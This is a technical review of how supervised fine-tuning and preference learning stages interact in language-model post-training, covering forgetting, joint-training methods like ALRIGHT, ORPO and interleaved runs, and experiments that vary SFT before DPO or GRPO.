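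Several settings that a developer controls therefore enter the theory only through the model they produce. The theory gives no rule for choosing the number or variety of demonstrations, the number of passes over them, or the learning rate. It predicts that longer SFT should make squeezing worse, but it doesn't predict when further SFT will do more harm through squeezing than good through better answers, or which answer will be most probable when DPO begins.

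The equation also doesn't establish how the two objectives are related. It describes the effects of both losses as changes to the same scores, which helps compare them, but any loss with a gradient fits this form. The sum implies that the order of the stages matters, because the terms of the second stage depend on the model produced by the first. But none of these experiments runs DPO before SFT, so they don't show which order gives the better model.

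The evidence is also limited in scope. The thesis calls the application to language models preliminary, since it covers only models of up to about 3 billion parameters and medium-sized datasets. The analysis also relies on the kernel being fairly stable and on *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token of a given answer from that answer's earlier tokens. For these reasons, Ren and Sutherland say the analysis doesn't apply directly to methods with a separate training signal for each token, in which they include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and PPO.

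Learning dynamics offers a partial theory of how the two stages connect. It identifies a mechanism by which SFT changes what DPO does, and it led to a change in the SFT data that improved the model after DPO. No theory yet predicts the final model from the training plan. That would require deriving the SFT model's distribution of answers from its demonstrations and settings, then showing how the negative pushes in one context spread to the others.

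## Forgetting between stages, and attempts to train on both at once

A neural network that trains on a second task often gets worse at the first, which researchers call *forgetting*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference learning change the same parameters, so whichever comes second can undo some of the effect of the first. Two groups claim to prove that this happens, and both recommend training on the two objectives together. Their proofs support that advice less than they seem to, and attempts at joint training have had conflicting results.

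### A proof with one parameter

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, judge a model by a weighted average of its two losses, using direct preference optimization (DPO) for the preference loss:

$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda\, f_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\, f_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)$$

A developer who cares equally about the two objectives sets $\lambda=\tfrac12$, and the best trade-off is then the model with the lowest average of the two. They prove that for some datasets, sequential training ends at least a constant amount above that lowest average, however long both stages run.

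They prove it for a *linear-softmax* model:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi_{y,x})}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta^\top\phi_{y',x})}$$

Each answer has a fixed list of features $\phi_{y,x}$, and training changes only the weights $\theta$. This describes a network in which only the last layer learns. Both losses are convex in this setting, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

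The theorem shows only that bad datasets exist, and its proof constructs one. This dataset has one preference pair and one demonstration, on different prompts, and the parameter $\theta$ is a single number. The features give the chosen answer probability $\sigma(-\theta/2)$ and the demonstrated answer probability $\sigma(\theta/2)$. These add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{5+\theta/2})$, and the SFT loss is $\log(1+e^{-\theta/2})$.

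| $\theta$ | Chosen answer | Demonstrated answer | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (best average) | 92.4% | 7.6% | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 (start of training) | 50% | 50% | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| 5 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 7.50 | 0.08 | 3.79 |

Training starts at $\theta=0$. A long DPO stage pushes $\theta$ below −10, and an equally long SFT stage then pushes it back to zero or above. The average loss ends at least 0.271 above its minimum. (The paper prints 0.257, but its formula gives 0.271.) The model that minimises the average loss is an odd compromise, since it gives the demonstrated answer only 7.6% of the time. This is because the reference model already strongly favours the chosen answer, and the DPO loss stays high unless the trained model favours it even more.

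The theorem covers only an algorithm that runs DPO before SFT, the reverse of common practice. This order occurs when someone fine-tunes an already aligned model on their own data, which is the case Fernando and colleagues have in mind. Their experiments cover both orders.

The same example can be run in the usual order, SFT and then DPO, with the SFT model as the reference, $\beta=1$, and the same learning rate and number of steps in both stages. DPO's updates then start at the same size as SFT's and shrink in the same way, so DPO moves $\theta$ back exactly as far as SFT moved it. If SFT raised the probability of the demonstrated answer from 50% to 92.4%, DPO returns it to 50%. The average loss ends 0.134 above the best value, and this gap approaches 0.347 as both stages get longer. The usual order therefore does not prevent forgetting in this example.

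In both orders, though, the second stage passes through the best trade-off before it ends. In the original example, SFT moves $\theta$ from below −10 to above zero, and the best value is −5. A developer who stopped the second stage at that value would lose nothing. The gap comes from running both stages for the same length of time, and the proof doesn't show that a sequence with well-chosen lengths would fail. But with many parameters, the path from one optimum to the other might miss the best trade-off. Fernando and colleagues illustrate this with a two-parameter model but don't prove it.

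They also argue that the KL penalty can't prevent forgetting, because the demonstrations and the preference pairs come from different distributions. This seems right for DPO, because its loss doesn't measure how well the model still fits the demonstrations.

### A proof for both orders

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) claim that the second stage degrades the first stage's results, whichever stage comes first. They analyse reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and assume that both stages draw prompts from the same distribution.

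Their first theorem takes an SFT model that matches the demonstrations exactly and then applies reinforcement learning until it reaches its optimum. The SFT loss changes by

$$C_1(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

Suppose the demonstrations give two answers 50% each, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The optimum multiplies the first answer's probability by $e$, so the two answers have weights of 1.359 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 1.859, gives probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The demonstrations are still split evenly, so the SFT loss is the plain average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and it rises from 0.693 to 0.813. The formula gives the same increase, $\log 1.859 - 0.5 = 0.120$. With $\beta=0.1$ the first answer becomes almost certain and the loss reaches 5.0.

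Niu and colleagues say the increase is strictly positive whenever the reward improves, but their proof only shows that it is at least zero. The proof is easy to complete, because the increase is zero only if all the model's answers to a prompt have the same reward, and in that case reinforcement learning changes nothing.

A bigger problem is that we learn little about reinforcement learning from the theorem. A model that matches the demonstrations exactly has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to its answers raises the loss, whether the change comes from reinforcement learning or from random noise in the parameters.

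In practice, SFT stops before the model matches the demonstrations exactly, so reinforcement learning can then lower or raise the SFT loss, depending on whether the rewards agree with the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations give the first answer 90% of the time, but after SFT the model gives it only 50% of the time. The same reinforcement learning raises that to 73.1%, and the SFT loss falls from 0.693 to 0.413. If the reward favoured the second answer instead, the loss would rise to 1.213.

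According to the second theorem, SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. The proof relies on a growth condition, under which the expected reward falls by at least some multiple of the KL divergence as the model moves away from the reinforcement-learning result. Niu and colleagues assert this condition without deriving it, on the grounds that the model is near a local maximum of the expected reward.

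But the KL penalty makes reinforcement learning stop before that maximum. In the two-answer example, it stops when the model gives the rewarded answer 73.1% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.731. SFT on demonstrations that give the rewarded answer 90% of the time would then raise the expected reward to 0.9. So the conclusion can fail when the demonstrations are good, and the growth condition assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to prove. A weaker proposition in the same paper only limits how much a small SFT update could raise the reward, so it isn't evidence of harm either.

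Niu and colleagues tested both claims on Qwen3-0.6B with one narrow task, judging whether English sentences were grammatical. The dataset had 10,657 examples from the linguistics literature. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with a reward of +1 for the right label and −1 for the wrong one.

When GRPO followed two passes of SFT, the SFT loss on test data rose immediately and eventually exceeded the base model's. In the reverse order, the reward dropped sharply as soon as SFT began. It ended at 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), below the base model's 0.385 (about 69%).

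The second result is strange because SFT trained the model on the correct labels and the reward was for giving those same labels, yet SFT left the model slightly worse than no training at all. That suggests a problem with the SFT run itself, such as overfitting, as much as a conflict between the stages. Measuring the base model's accuracy after SFT alone would help to separate the two explanations.

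Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat SFT and reinforcement learning as one joint optimisation problem. This doesn't follow from the theorems, because two objectives with different optima can't both reach them, whether training pursues them in turn or together. In the example with 50% demonstrations, a single run that minimises the SFT loss minus the expected reward ends with the first answer at a probability of 70.7% and an SFT loss of 0.787, again above the minimum of 0.693.

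### Whether a higher SFT loss is a harm

Preference learning is supposed to move the model away from the demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a preference stage because SFT imitates the bad demonstrations along with the good ones. If the reward in the two-answer example reflects what people want, then raising the probability of the better answer from 50% to 73% is the purpose of the second stage, and the rise in SFT loss only reflects that change.

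The loss can also rise when the answers don't change. Suppose a classifier labels 85% of sentences correctly. If it always gives its preferred label a probability of 85%, its average loss is 0.42. If training raises that probability to 99.9% without changing any labels, the loss rises to 1.04 and the accuracy is still 85%. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more certain, which may explain much of the rise that Niu and colleagues observed. They report no accuracy for that order, so nobody can tell whether the model got worse at judging sentences.

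Forgetting is clearly harmful when a developer still wants the earlier skill and an independent test shows that it has declined, as happened with InstructGPT on public benchmarks. The size of such losses seems to depend on what the model learns and in which order. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with two DPO stages, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness, so its results apply to SFT only by analogy. It measured the margin, which is how much more implicit reward the chosen answer gets than the rejected one.

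| Order | First skill's margin after stage 1 | After stage 2 | Change | Pairs still ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 | −24% | 61.4% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 | −69% | 55.4% |

Both models forgot part of the first skill but still ranked more than half of its pairs correctly. The two goals conflicted from the start, since a model trained on harmlessness alone ranked only 38.1% of the helpfulness pairs correctly. Even so, the model trained in one order lost almost three times as much of its margin as the model trained in the other. A theorem that establishes only that forgetting occurs can't predict a difference like this.

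### Switching between the losses at every step

Fernando and colleagues propose two ways to train on both objectives in one run. The obvious method, which they call Mix, computes both losses at every step and minimises their weighted sum. It needs more time and memory because the losses use data in different formats.

Their first method, ALRIGHT, takes each step on the DPO loss with probability $\lambda$ and on the SFT loss otherwise, so on average it follows the gradient of the weighted loss. For the linear-softmax model, they prove that the distance from the best trade-off shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, for any dataset. In the one-parameter example, ALRIGHT would settle near $\theta=-5$.

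The second method, MAXRIGHT, checks how far each loss is from the best value that training on it alone can reach. It multiplies these distances by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, then takes a step on the loss with the larger result. To save memory, it runs the full check only every ten steps.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The demonstrations were instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and the preference pairs came from a version of Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The sequential runs did SFT first and split four passes between the two stages. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the chosen answer in the preference data.

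| Method | MMLU, more SFT (%) | MMLU, equal (%) | MMLU, more DPO (%) | Win rate, more SFT (%) | Win rate, equal (%) | Win rate, more DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

The paper reports gains over sequential training of up to 3% on MMLU and 31% in win rate (both in percentage points). The MMLU results are mixed, since ALRIGHT scored slightly below the sequential model when the weights were equal, and MAXRIGHT did when there was more SFT. The win rates are much more convincing, because all nine joint runs beat all three sequential runs by at least 16 points. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT also took little more time than sequential training, whereas Mix took up to 58% more.

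Smaller runs with Pythia-1B support the claim that the last stage dominates. When DPO came first, the sequential models were biased towards the SFT loss, even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. When SFT came first, the sequential models did better than the joint methods on the DPO loss and worse on the SFT loss.

However, these experiments favoured the joint methods in several ways. Fernando and colleagues stopped the joint runs once they reached a target trade-off but applied no stopping rule to the sequential runs, which also lack one in the one-parameter example. They also used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ in every stage, a hundred times the rate that Wang and colleagues describe as usual for DPO. LoRA generally needs higher rates than training all the parameters, but a DPO stage at this rate may still have erased more than usual.

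The results also don't include a model trained with SFT alone. The GPT-4 demonstrations were probably better than many of the chosen answers in the dialogues. In one of the paper's samples, a user asked what goes in a tackle box. The sequential model began "Lures for fish. And stuff." and then wrote as if it were taking a worm from a container, while ALRIGHT's model gave a sensible list. If SFT alone scored around 85% with the same judge, the joint methods would mainly have reduced the damage from DPO. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the models learned both objectives well.

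The joint methods also used an SFT model. DPO needs a reference model, which Fernando and colleagues made by running four passes of SFT on 24,000 demonstrations. Their results are therefore evidence for continuing SFT during preference learning, but they don't show whether the separate SFT run could be dropped.

### Putting a likelihood term in the preference loss

A simpler approach is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answers of the preference pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. This needs no extra data, and it counters DPO's tendency to make the chosen answers less likely.

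The preference pair from the opening section shows how much weight the added SFT term must have. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss was 0.650 when the chosen answer rose from 10% to 12% and 0.626 when it fell to 8%. The corresponding SFT losses were 2.12 and 2.53. The total loss is lower for the rise when the SFT term's weight is above about 0.06.

A weight of 1 would give the SFT term far more influence than DPO. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability has a magnitude of $\beta/2$, which is 0.05 here, compared with 1 for an SFT loss with a weight of 1. With $\beta=0.01$, the SFT gradient would be 200 times as large. Much training software averages the SFT loss over an answer's tokens, which divides this ratio by the number of tokens. The same SFT weight can therefore give the two losses quite different relative influence in different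 projects.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, goes further and removes both the reference model and the separate SFT stage. Its loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y)=\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the answer's probability, adjusted for its length. The first term is SFT on the chosen answer, and the second penalises the model for giving the rejected answer similar odds. With no reference model in the formula, training can start from a base model.

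ORPO's scores are respectable but not outstanding. Wang and colleagues reprint results from the SimPO project, where ORPO had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 14.7% with Mistral-7B and 12.2% with Llama-3-8B. R-DPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for answer length, scored 17.4% and 17.6%. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with their own, and their table gives the wrong model names for the reprinted figures.

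CPO and SLiC-HF also combine a likelihood term on the chosen answer with a loss that compares the chosen and rejected answers without a reference model. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran both methods as baselines in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. Here are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO (%) | CPO (%) | SLiC-HF (%) |
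|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 22.6 | 13.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 24.3 | 22.3 | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 34.9 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 38.1 | 36.7 |

DPO scored highest for every starting model, though its lead over CPO was sometimes tiny. Without the correction for length, CPO scored higher than DPO on two of the four starting models. These results don't show that the likelihood term does harm, since both methods that include it also drop DPO's reference model. Every run started from a model that had already undergone SFT, so the runs can't show whether a combined loss could replace that first stage.

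The paper is mainly about a different way the SFT model affects DPO. On many pairs, the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. DPO measures improvement over the reference, so it gives a pair less weight once the model does better than the reference, even if the model still ranks the pair wrongly. Suppose $\beta=1$, the reference's log-probability for the chosen answer is 3 below that for the rejected one, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. The pair's weight is then only 12% of its maximum. Even a reference model that had already had preference training ranked about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback wrongly.

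An SFT term on the chosen answers would keep training the model on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO (unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues), instead treats the reference as neutral on those pairs. Starting from the same SFT model as DPO, it raised the share of evaluation pairs ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons. Some of the problems SFT causes for DPO can evidently be fixed within the second stage, without merging the two stages.

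### Joint runs that failed

Wang and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect joint training to work. If SFT and DPO both fit an implicit reward, one run should be able to fit it to both kinds of data. They trained on UltraFeedback with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

and adjusted $\lambda$ during training according to how many preference pairs the model ranked correctly. They tried various settings for this adjustment and report that all of them led to poor results, though they give no scores.

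Their explanation is that a stronger SFT term puts probability back on bad answers and so counteracts the squeezing effect. They therefore treat squeezing as useful, whereas Ren and Sutherland regard it mostly as a fault of DPO.

The failure may have a simpler cause. According to the paper, $\lambda$ is halved when the accuracy minus its target is below a threshold and doubled otherwise. Read literally, this rule lowers the weight on DPO whenever the model ranks too few pairs correctly, which is when DPO is most needed. The intended rule may have used the absolute difference, or the code may have differed from the text. But if the code followed the printed rule, the failure is weak evidence about joint training in general.

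The relative strength of the two terms could also have mattered. Wang and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ in their DPO experiments. If they kept that value here, the DPO term would have started out much weaker than the SFT term.

A second experiment split the SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated between SFT and DPO. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after each stage.

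| Round | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Each return to SFT brought the score back to about 5%, roughly where it had been after the first SFT stage. In the second and third rounds, DPO made up the drop and reached a higher score each time, so the model hadn't forgotten everything. But DPO brought no improvement in the last round. No SFT stage followed, so SFT can't have erased a gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict in their setting, but say joint training might still work in other domains.

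### Why the results conflict

The interleaved run contradicts Fernando and colleagues less than it appears to. It repeated sequential training four times, with long blocks of each loss, while ALRIGHT switches between losses at random from one step to the next. In the one-parameter example, long blocks would swing $\theta$ back and forth between the two optima, and frequent switching would hold it near the best average. Fernando and colleagues saw similar oscillation when MAXRIGHT compared the two losses only every 1,000 steps, and training ended far from a good trade-off. Learning rates may have made the swings worse, since the usual rate for SFT is forty times that for DPO.

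The quality of the two datasets probably matters more. Fernando and colleagues used strong demonstrations from GPT-4 and preference pairs whose chosen answers were often mediocre, so a model that remembered its SFT did well. For Wang and colleagues, the preference data was better than the demonstrations. SFT on their conversations gave a win rate of around 5%, and DPO on UltraFeedback could raise it to nearly 20% in an ordinary two-stage run, so preserving more of the SFT stage meant preserving the less useful training.

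The choice of measure reinforces this. GPT-4 Turbo judged the first group's models against the chosen answers in the preference data, and a model that writes like GPT-4 should win most of those comparisons. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model with GPT-4, so writing like GPT-4 helps much less. Neither measure shows whether the model learned what it could from both datasets.

The projects also used the SFT term for different purposes:

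| Attempt | What the SFT term trains on | How it combines with the preference loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Chosen answers | Small added term | Used in the released model |
| ORPO | Chosen answers | Sum, with no reference model | Below R-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 |
| CPO and SLiC-HF | Chosen answers | Sum, with no reference model | Below DPO with length control |
| ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT | Separate demonstrations | One loss per step | Well above sequential training in win rate |
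| Wang and colleagues, joint loss | Probably chosen answers | Sum with a changing weight | Poor, no scores given |
| Wang and colleagues, interleaved | Separate demonstrations | Four long blocks of each | 13.3% at best, 5.0% at the end |

An SFT term on the chosen answers mainly keeps those answers from losing probability. Both this term and the preference loss favor the chosen answer, so the main risk is that the SFT term dominates and reduces preference learning to imitation. An SFT term on separate demonstrations protects skills that the preference data may not cover, much as InstructGPT's pretraining term did. It can conflict with the preference loss through shared parameters even when the two datasets have no prompts in common, as in the one-parameter proof.

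It is unclear how much real datasets conflict in this way. Fernando and colleagues looked for prompts in their preference data that resembled prompts in their SFT data. Even the closest matches were moderately similar, more in sentence structure than in meaning. Some similar prompts had very different answers, which may indicate a conflict, but Fernando and colleagues describe this evidence as less conclusive than their constructed example.

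A fairer comparison would use the same pair of datasets for every method, include a model trained with SFT alone, and tune the length and learning rate of the second stage as carefully as the weights of the joint loss. It would also do the joint runs both with the SFT term on the chosen answers and with it on separate demonstrations. It would need to test more than one mixture of demonstrations and preferences, because Raghavendra and colleagues found in their budget-splitting experiments that the balance between the two changes the result even in sequential training.

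## Experiments that vary the first stage and measure after the second

The most direct way to study the combined effect of the two stages is to train several SFT models that differ in one respect, put each through the same second stage, and compare the final models. A theory of how the stages combine should predict which SFT model will lead to the best final model before anyone runs the second stage. Several groups have published such experiments since 2025. Some use preference learning as the second stage, while others use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and so bear on preference learning only by analogy.

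### How long to run SFT before DPO

Wang and colleagues saved copies of a model at several points during SFT on UltraChat-200K and ran DPO on each copy. The AlpacaEval 2 score after DPO rose quickly with the first SFT steps and levelled off by about step 150. At 128 conversations per step, that is about 19,200 conversations, roughly a tenth of the dataset. This fits the same paper's finding that SFT with a lower learning rate led to better models after DPO.

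Their explanation uses the implicit reward. On their theory, the base model is already optimal for some reward, but that reward may be far from what users want. SFT moves it into a reasonable range, and DPO then refines it. As evidence they track a quantity computed from the model's logits $l_a$ for the first token of the answer:

$$V = \log\sum_a e^{l_a}$$

$V$ rose and levelled off at about the same time as the score. But adding a constant to every logit changes $V$ without changing any probability, so the SFT loss doesn't determine the level of $V$. Many quantities change quickly at the start of training and slowly later, and $V$ may be one of them. A better test would be to find two SFT runs in which $V$ levels off at different times, and check whether the results after DPO do too.

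Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, found no such early plateau. They trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test item pairs a vulnerable piece of code with its patched version. The model passes an item only if it correctly explains the flaw in the vulnerable version and recognises that the patched version no longer has it. For SFT, a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote eight analyses of each piece of code, and a judge model filtered out the wrong ones. For DPO, the SFT model wrote the eight analyses, and the judge sorted them into chosen and rejected answers.

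Going from one pass of SFT to five raised the success rate by a relative 34.9% after DPO and 14.5% after ORPO. ORPO doesn't need a separate SFT stage, but Li and colleagues started it from the same SFT models to make the comparison fair. ORPO did better than DPO after one pass of SFT and worse after five. That makes sense if ORPO's likelihood term makes up for some of the missing imitation, which DPO can't do.

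### What could reconcile the two results

The number of SFT examples doesn't explain the difference. One pass in the vulnerability study covered at most 15,594 examples, so five passes covered at most about 78,000, counting repeats. The plateau on UltraChat began at about 19,200, so the UltraChat curve was flat over much of the same range in which the vulnerability study's curve kept rising.

Task difficulty is a more likely reason. A base model has been trained on a great deal of helpful prose, and a short SFT run may be enough to make it write that way. Finding a flaw requires following code across several functions, in inputs that average more than 2,200 tokens, and noticing what a small patch changed. SFT transferred reasoning from a stronger model, and the SFT model's own success rate kept rising with each pass. By contrast, the fully trained SFT models of Wang and colleagues won only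 about 6% of AlpacaEval comparisons before DPO. Further training on their demonstrations apparently would not have raised that win rate much.

The preference data differed as well. UltraFeedback is a fixed set of pairs written by other models, while in the vulnerability study the pairs came from the SFT model, so the second stage may not have been held fixed. A pair needs a right and a wrong answer to the same question. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, eight attempts include a right one for 34% of questions, and at 15% they do for 73%. If the team drew new pairs from each SFT model, the better models also got more preference data, and some of the gain credited to longer SFT may have come from DPO training on more pairs.

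Pairs the model wrote itself should also reduce the squeezing effect, so a long SFT stage may do less harm before DPO on the model's own analyses than before DPO on UltraFeedback. In the UltraChat experiment, the benefit and harm of longer SFT might roughly cancel, which would look like a plateau.

Finally, the success rate for vulnerabilities magnifies improvements in a way that AlpacaEval does not, because the model must be right on both versions. If a model is right 60% of the time on each version, independently, it gets both right 36% of the time. At 70%, it gets both right 49% of the time. A relative gain of 17% on each version thus becomes a gain of 36% on the pair. The 34.9% gain would therefore require a relative gain of only about 16% on each version.

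Swapping the preference data would help separate these explanations. DPO would train the UltraChat models on pairs of their own outputs and the vulnerability models on one fixed set of pairs. If longer SFT then helped the UltraChat models and stopped helping the vulnerability models, the source of the pairs would matter more than the task.

### Which stage sets a model's values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, varied what the demonstrations contained instead of how long SFT ran. They measured the stance a model takes on contested questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Their test has 550 questions on 11 topics. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o rated each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. (In a manual check of 100 answers, the researchers agreed with its ratings 92% of the time.)

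They trained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with three to eight billion parameters on two SFT datasets, neither designed to teach opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with an OpenAI model, and 72.3% of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant answers are supportive. The models took on these tendencies, often very early in training. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the run. Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by only 1 point and its supportive share by 15.

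Preference learning on UltraFeedback then changed the stances much less. The table shows how the neutral share moved during that stage, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal to no drift, which seems to understate the change. Every method made the answers less neutral on every topic, and a shift of 24 points is more than half the size of the largest SFT change they highlight. Still, the profile set by SFT mostly remained.

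They suspected that the data, more than the algorithms, caused this stability. In UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, the chosen and rejected answers usually take a similar stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supporting answers were labelled as chosen, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the labels were reversed, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but only partway.

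The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty predicts this asymmetry, because preference learning multiplies the odds that the SFT model starts with. Suppose it multiplies the odds of the favoured stance by 10. If SFT has already raised that stance to 40%, preference learning raises it to 87%. If SFT has lowered it to 5%, the same amount of training raises it to only 34%, which is not enough to reverse the shift.

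Two other results fit the formula badly. First, PPO and DPO have the same optimum under the usual assumptions, yet PPO did not move the model and DPO moved it by 53 points. This difference partly reflects the chosen settings, since PPO did move the model further with a smaller $\beta$. Second, the paper reports that a smaller $\beta$ kept the DPO model closer to its SFT starting point, which is the reverse of what the formula implies. The runs may have stopped far from the optimum, because DPO's gradient starts out proportional to $\beta$ and a small $\beta$ could therefore mean slow learning. This explanation is uncertain, since common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients and should cancel much of the effect.

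### When a better SFT score misleads

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues studied the same question for RLVR. They trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours, and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks. They note that companies often give the two stages to different teams, each with its own targets, so the SFT team tends to hand over whichever model scores best after SFT.

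That score did not reliably predict the final results. In one set of runs with Llama-3-8B, it explained 43% of their variation. More passes over the same data were one source of error. Mistral-NeMo-12B's score after SFT kept improving for up to four passes, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two. For Qwen3-4B, more SFT raised the score before reinforcement learning well above the base model's but lowered the score after reinforcement learning.

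Short worked solutions were another source of error. They raised the SFT score fastest, but models trained on them gained less from reinforcement learning and ended with lower scores than models trained on solutions of mixed lengths. Short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but perhaps gains little from them.

These results don't support using as little SFT as possible. With the same SFT budget, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Also, the Llama and Mistral models had already been instruction-tuned, so SFT here was an additional round for them. Only the Qwen model was a base model.

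Kang and colleagues found two measures that predict the final result better than the score after SFT does. One is the loss on held-out examples, which rises when SFT overfits. The other is *pass@k* for a large $k$, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. These measures increased the explained share of variation in the final result by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

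A hypothetical example shows why pass@k can be more informative. Model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, so its accuracy is 50% however many attempts it gets. Model B solves every problem 30% of the time. Model A has the better SFT score, but all its answers to a given problem earn the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. With eight answers per group, 94% of Model B's groups contain both successes and failures, which GRPO can learn from.

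Something similar happened in Qu's digit-string experiments. Some of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models had been trained on only one of the two operations by itself, and the other appeared in their training only inside worked sequences.

| SFT | Pass@1 before GRPO (%) | Pass@64 before GRPO (%) | Pass@1 after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, then 300 sequences | 0.5 | 9.3 | 39.9 |
| Both operations, then 100 sequences | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 |

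The model whose single-attempt accuracy was one-ninth of the other's finished ahead, as its higher pass@64 would suggest. Yet it almost never performed the second operation correctly when asked for it alone. Its lead in pass@64 was only three of 150 problems, so the result is more an illustration than a test.

InstructGPT's developers kept running SFT while the held-out loss worsened, but they judged the SFT models by scores taken before preference learning. Scores of this kind were misleading in the mathematics experiments. The developers' choice may still have been right, since preference learning on open-ended requests is a different task.

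### Wrong sums in the right format

If the SFT score matters so little, the demonstrations may not need to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this for RLVR with OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. A program corrupted the worked solutions by inserting an error into one step and carrying it through to the final answer, by doing the same but restoring the correct answer, or by changing only the answer. The researchers also varied the kind of error, its position and the share of corrupted examples. Together with a clean dataset, this gave 361 SFT models.

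After SFT, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupted. (These figures count a problem as solved if either of two attempts is right.) After GRPO, average accuracy was about 60% at every level of corruption. Even the worst of the 361 models finished 1.83 points below the one that started from clean data.

One of the SFT models had an accuracy of just 0.04% before GRPO, or about one correct answer in 2,500. Reinforcement learning could still rescue it, because GRPO drew eight answers at each of 40,000 steps, or 320,000 in all. Even without any improvement, the model would have produced about 128 correct answers. The harm was also greatest when the examples had correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, so a model trained on them may have needed to change only its last line.

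Misra and colleagues report no significant correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.00 depending on the number of attempts. But nearly all the final accuracies are within two points of each other, which left little variation to correlate with. The result shows that GRPO removed the effect of these errors, but the choice of SFT data may still matter, as another part of the same study suggests.

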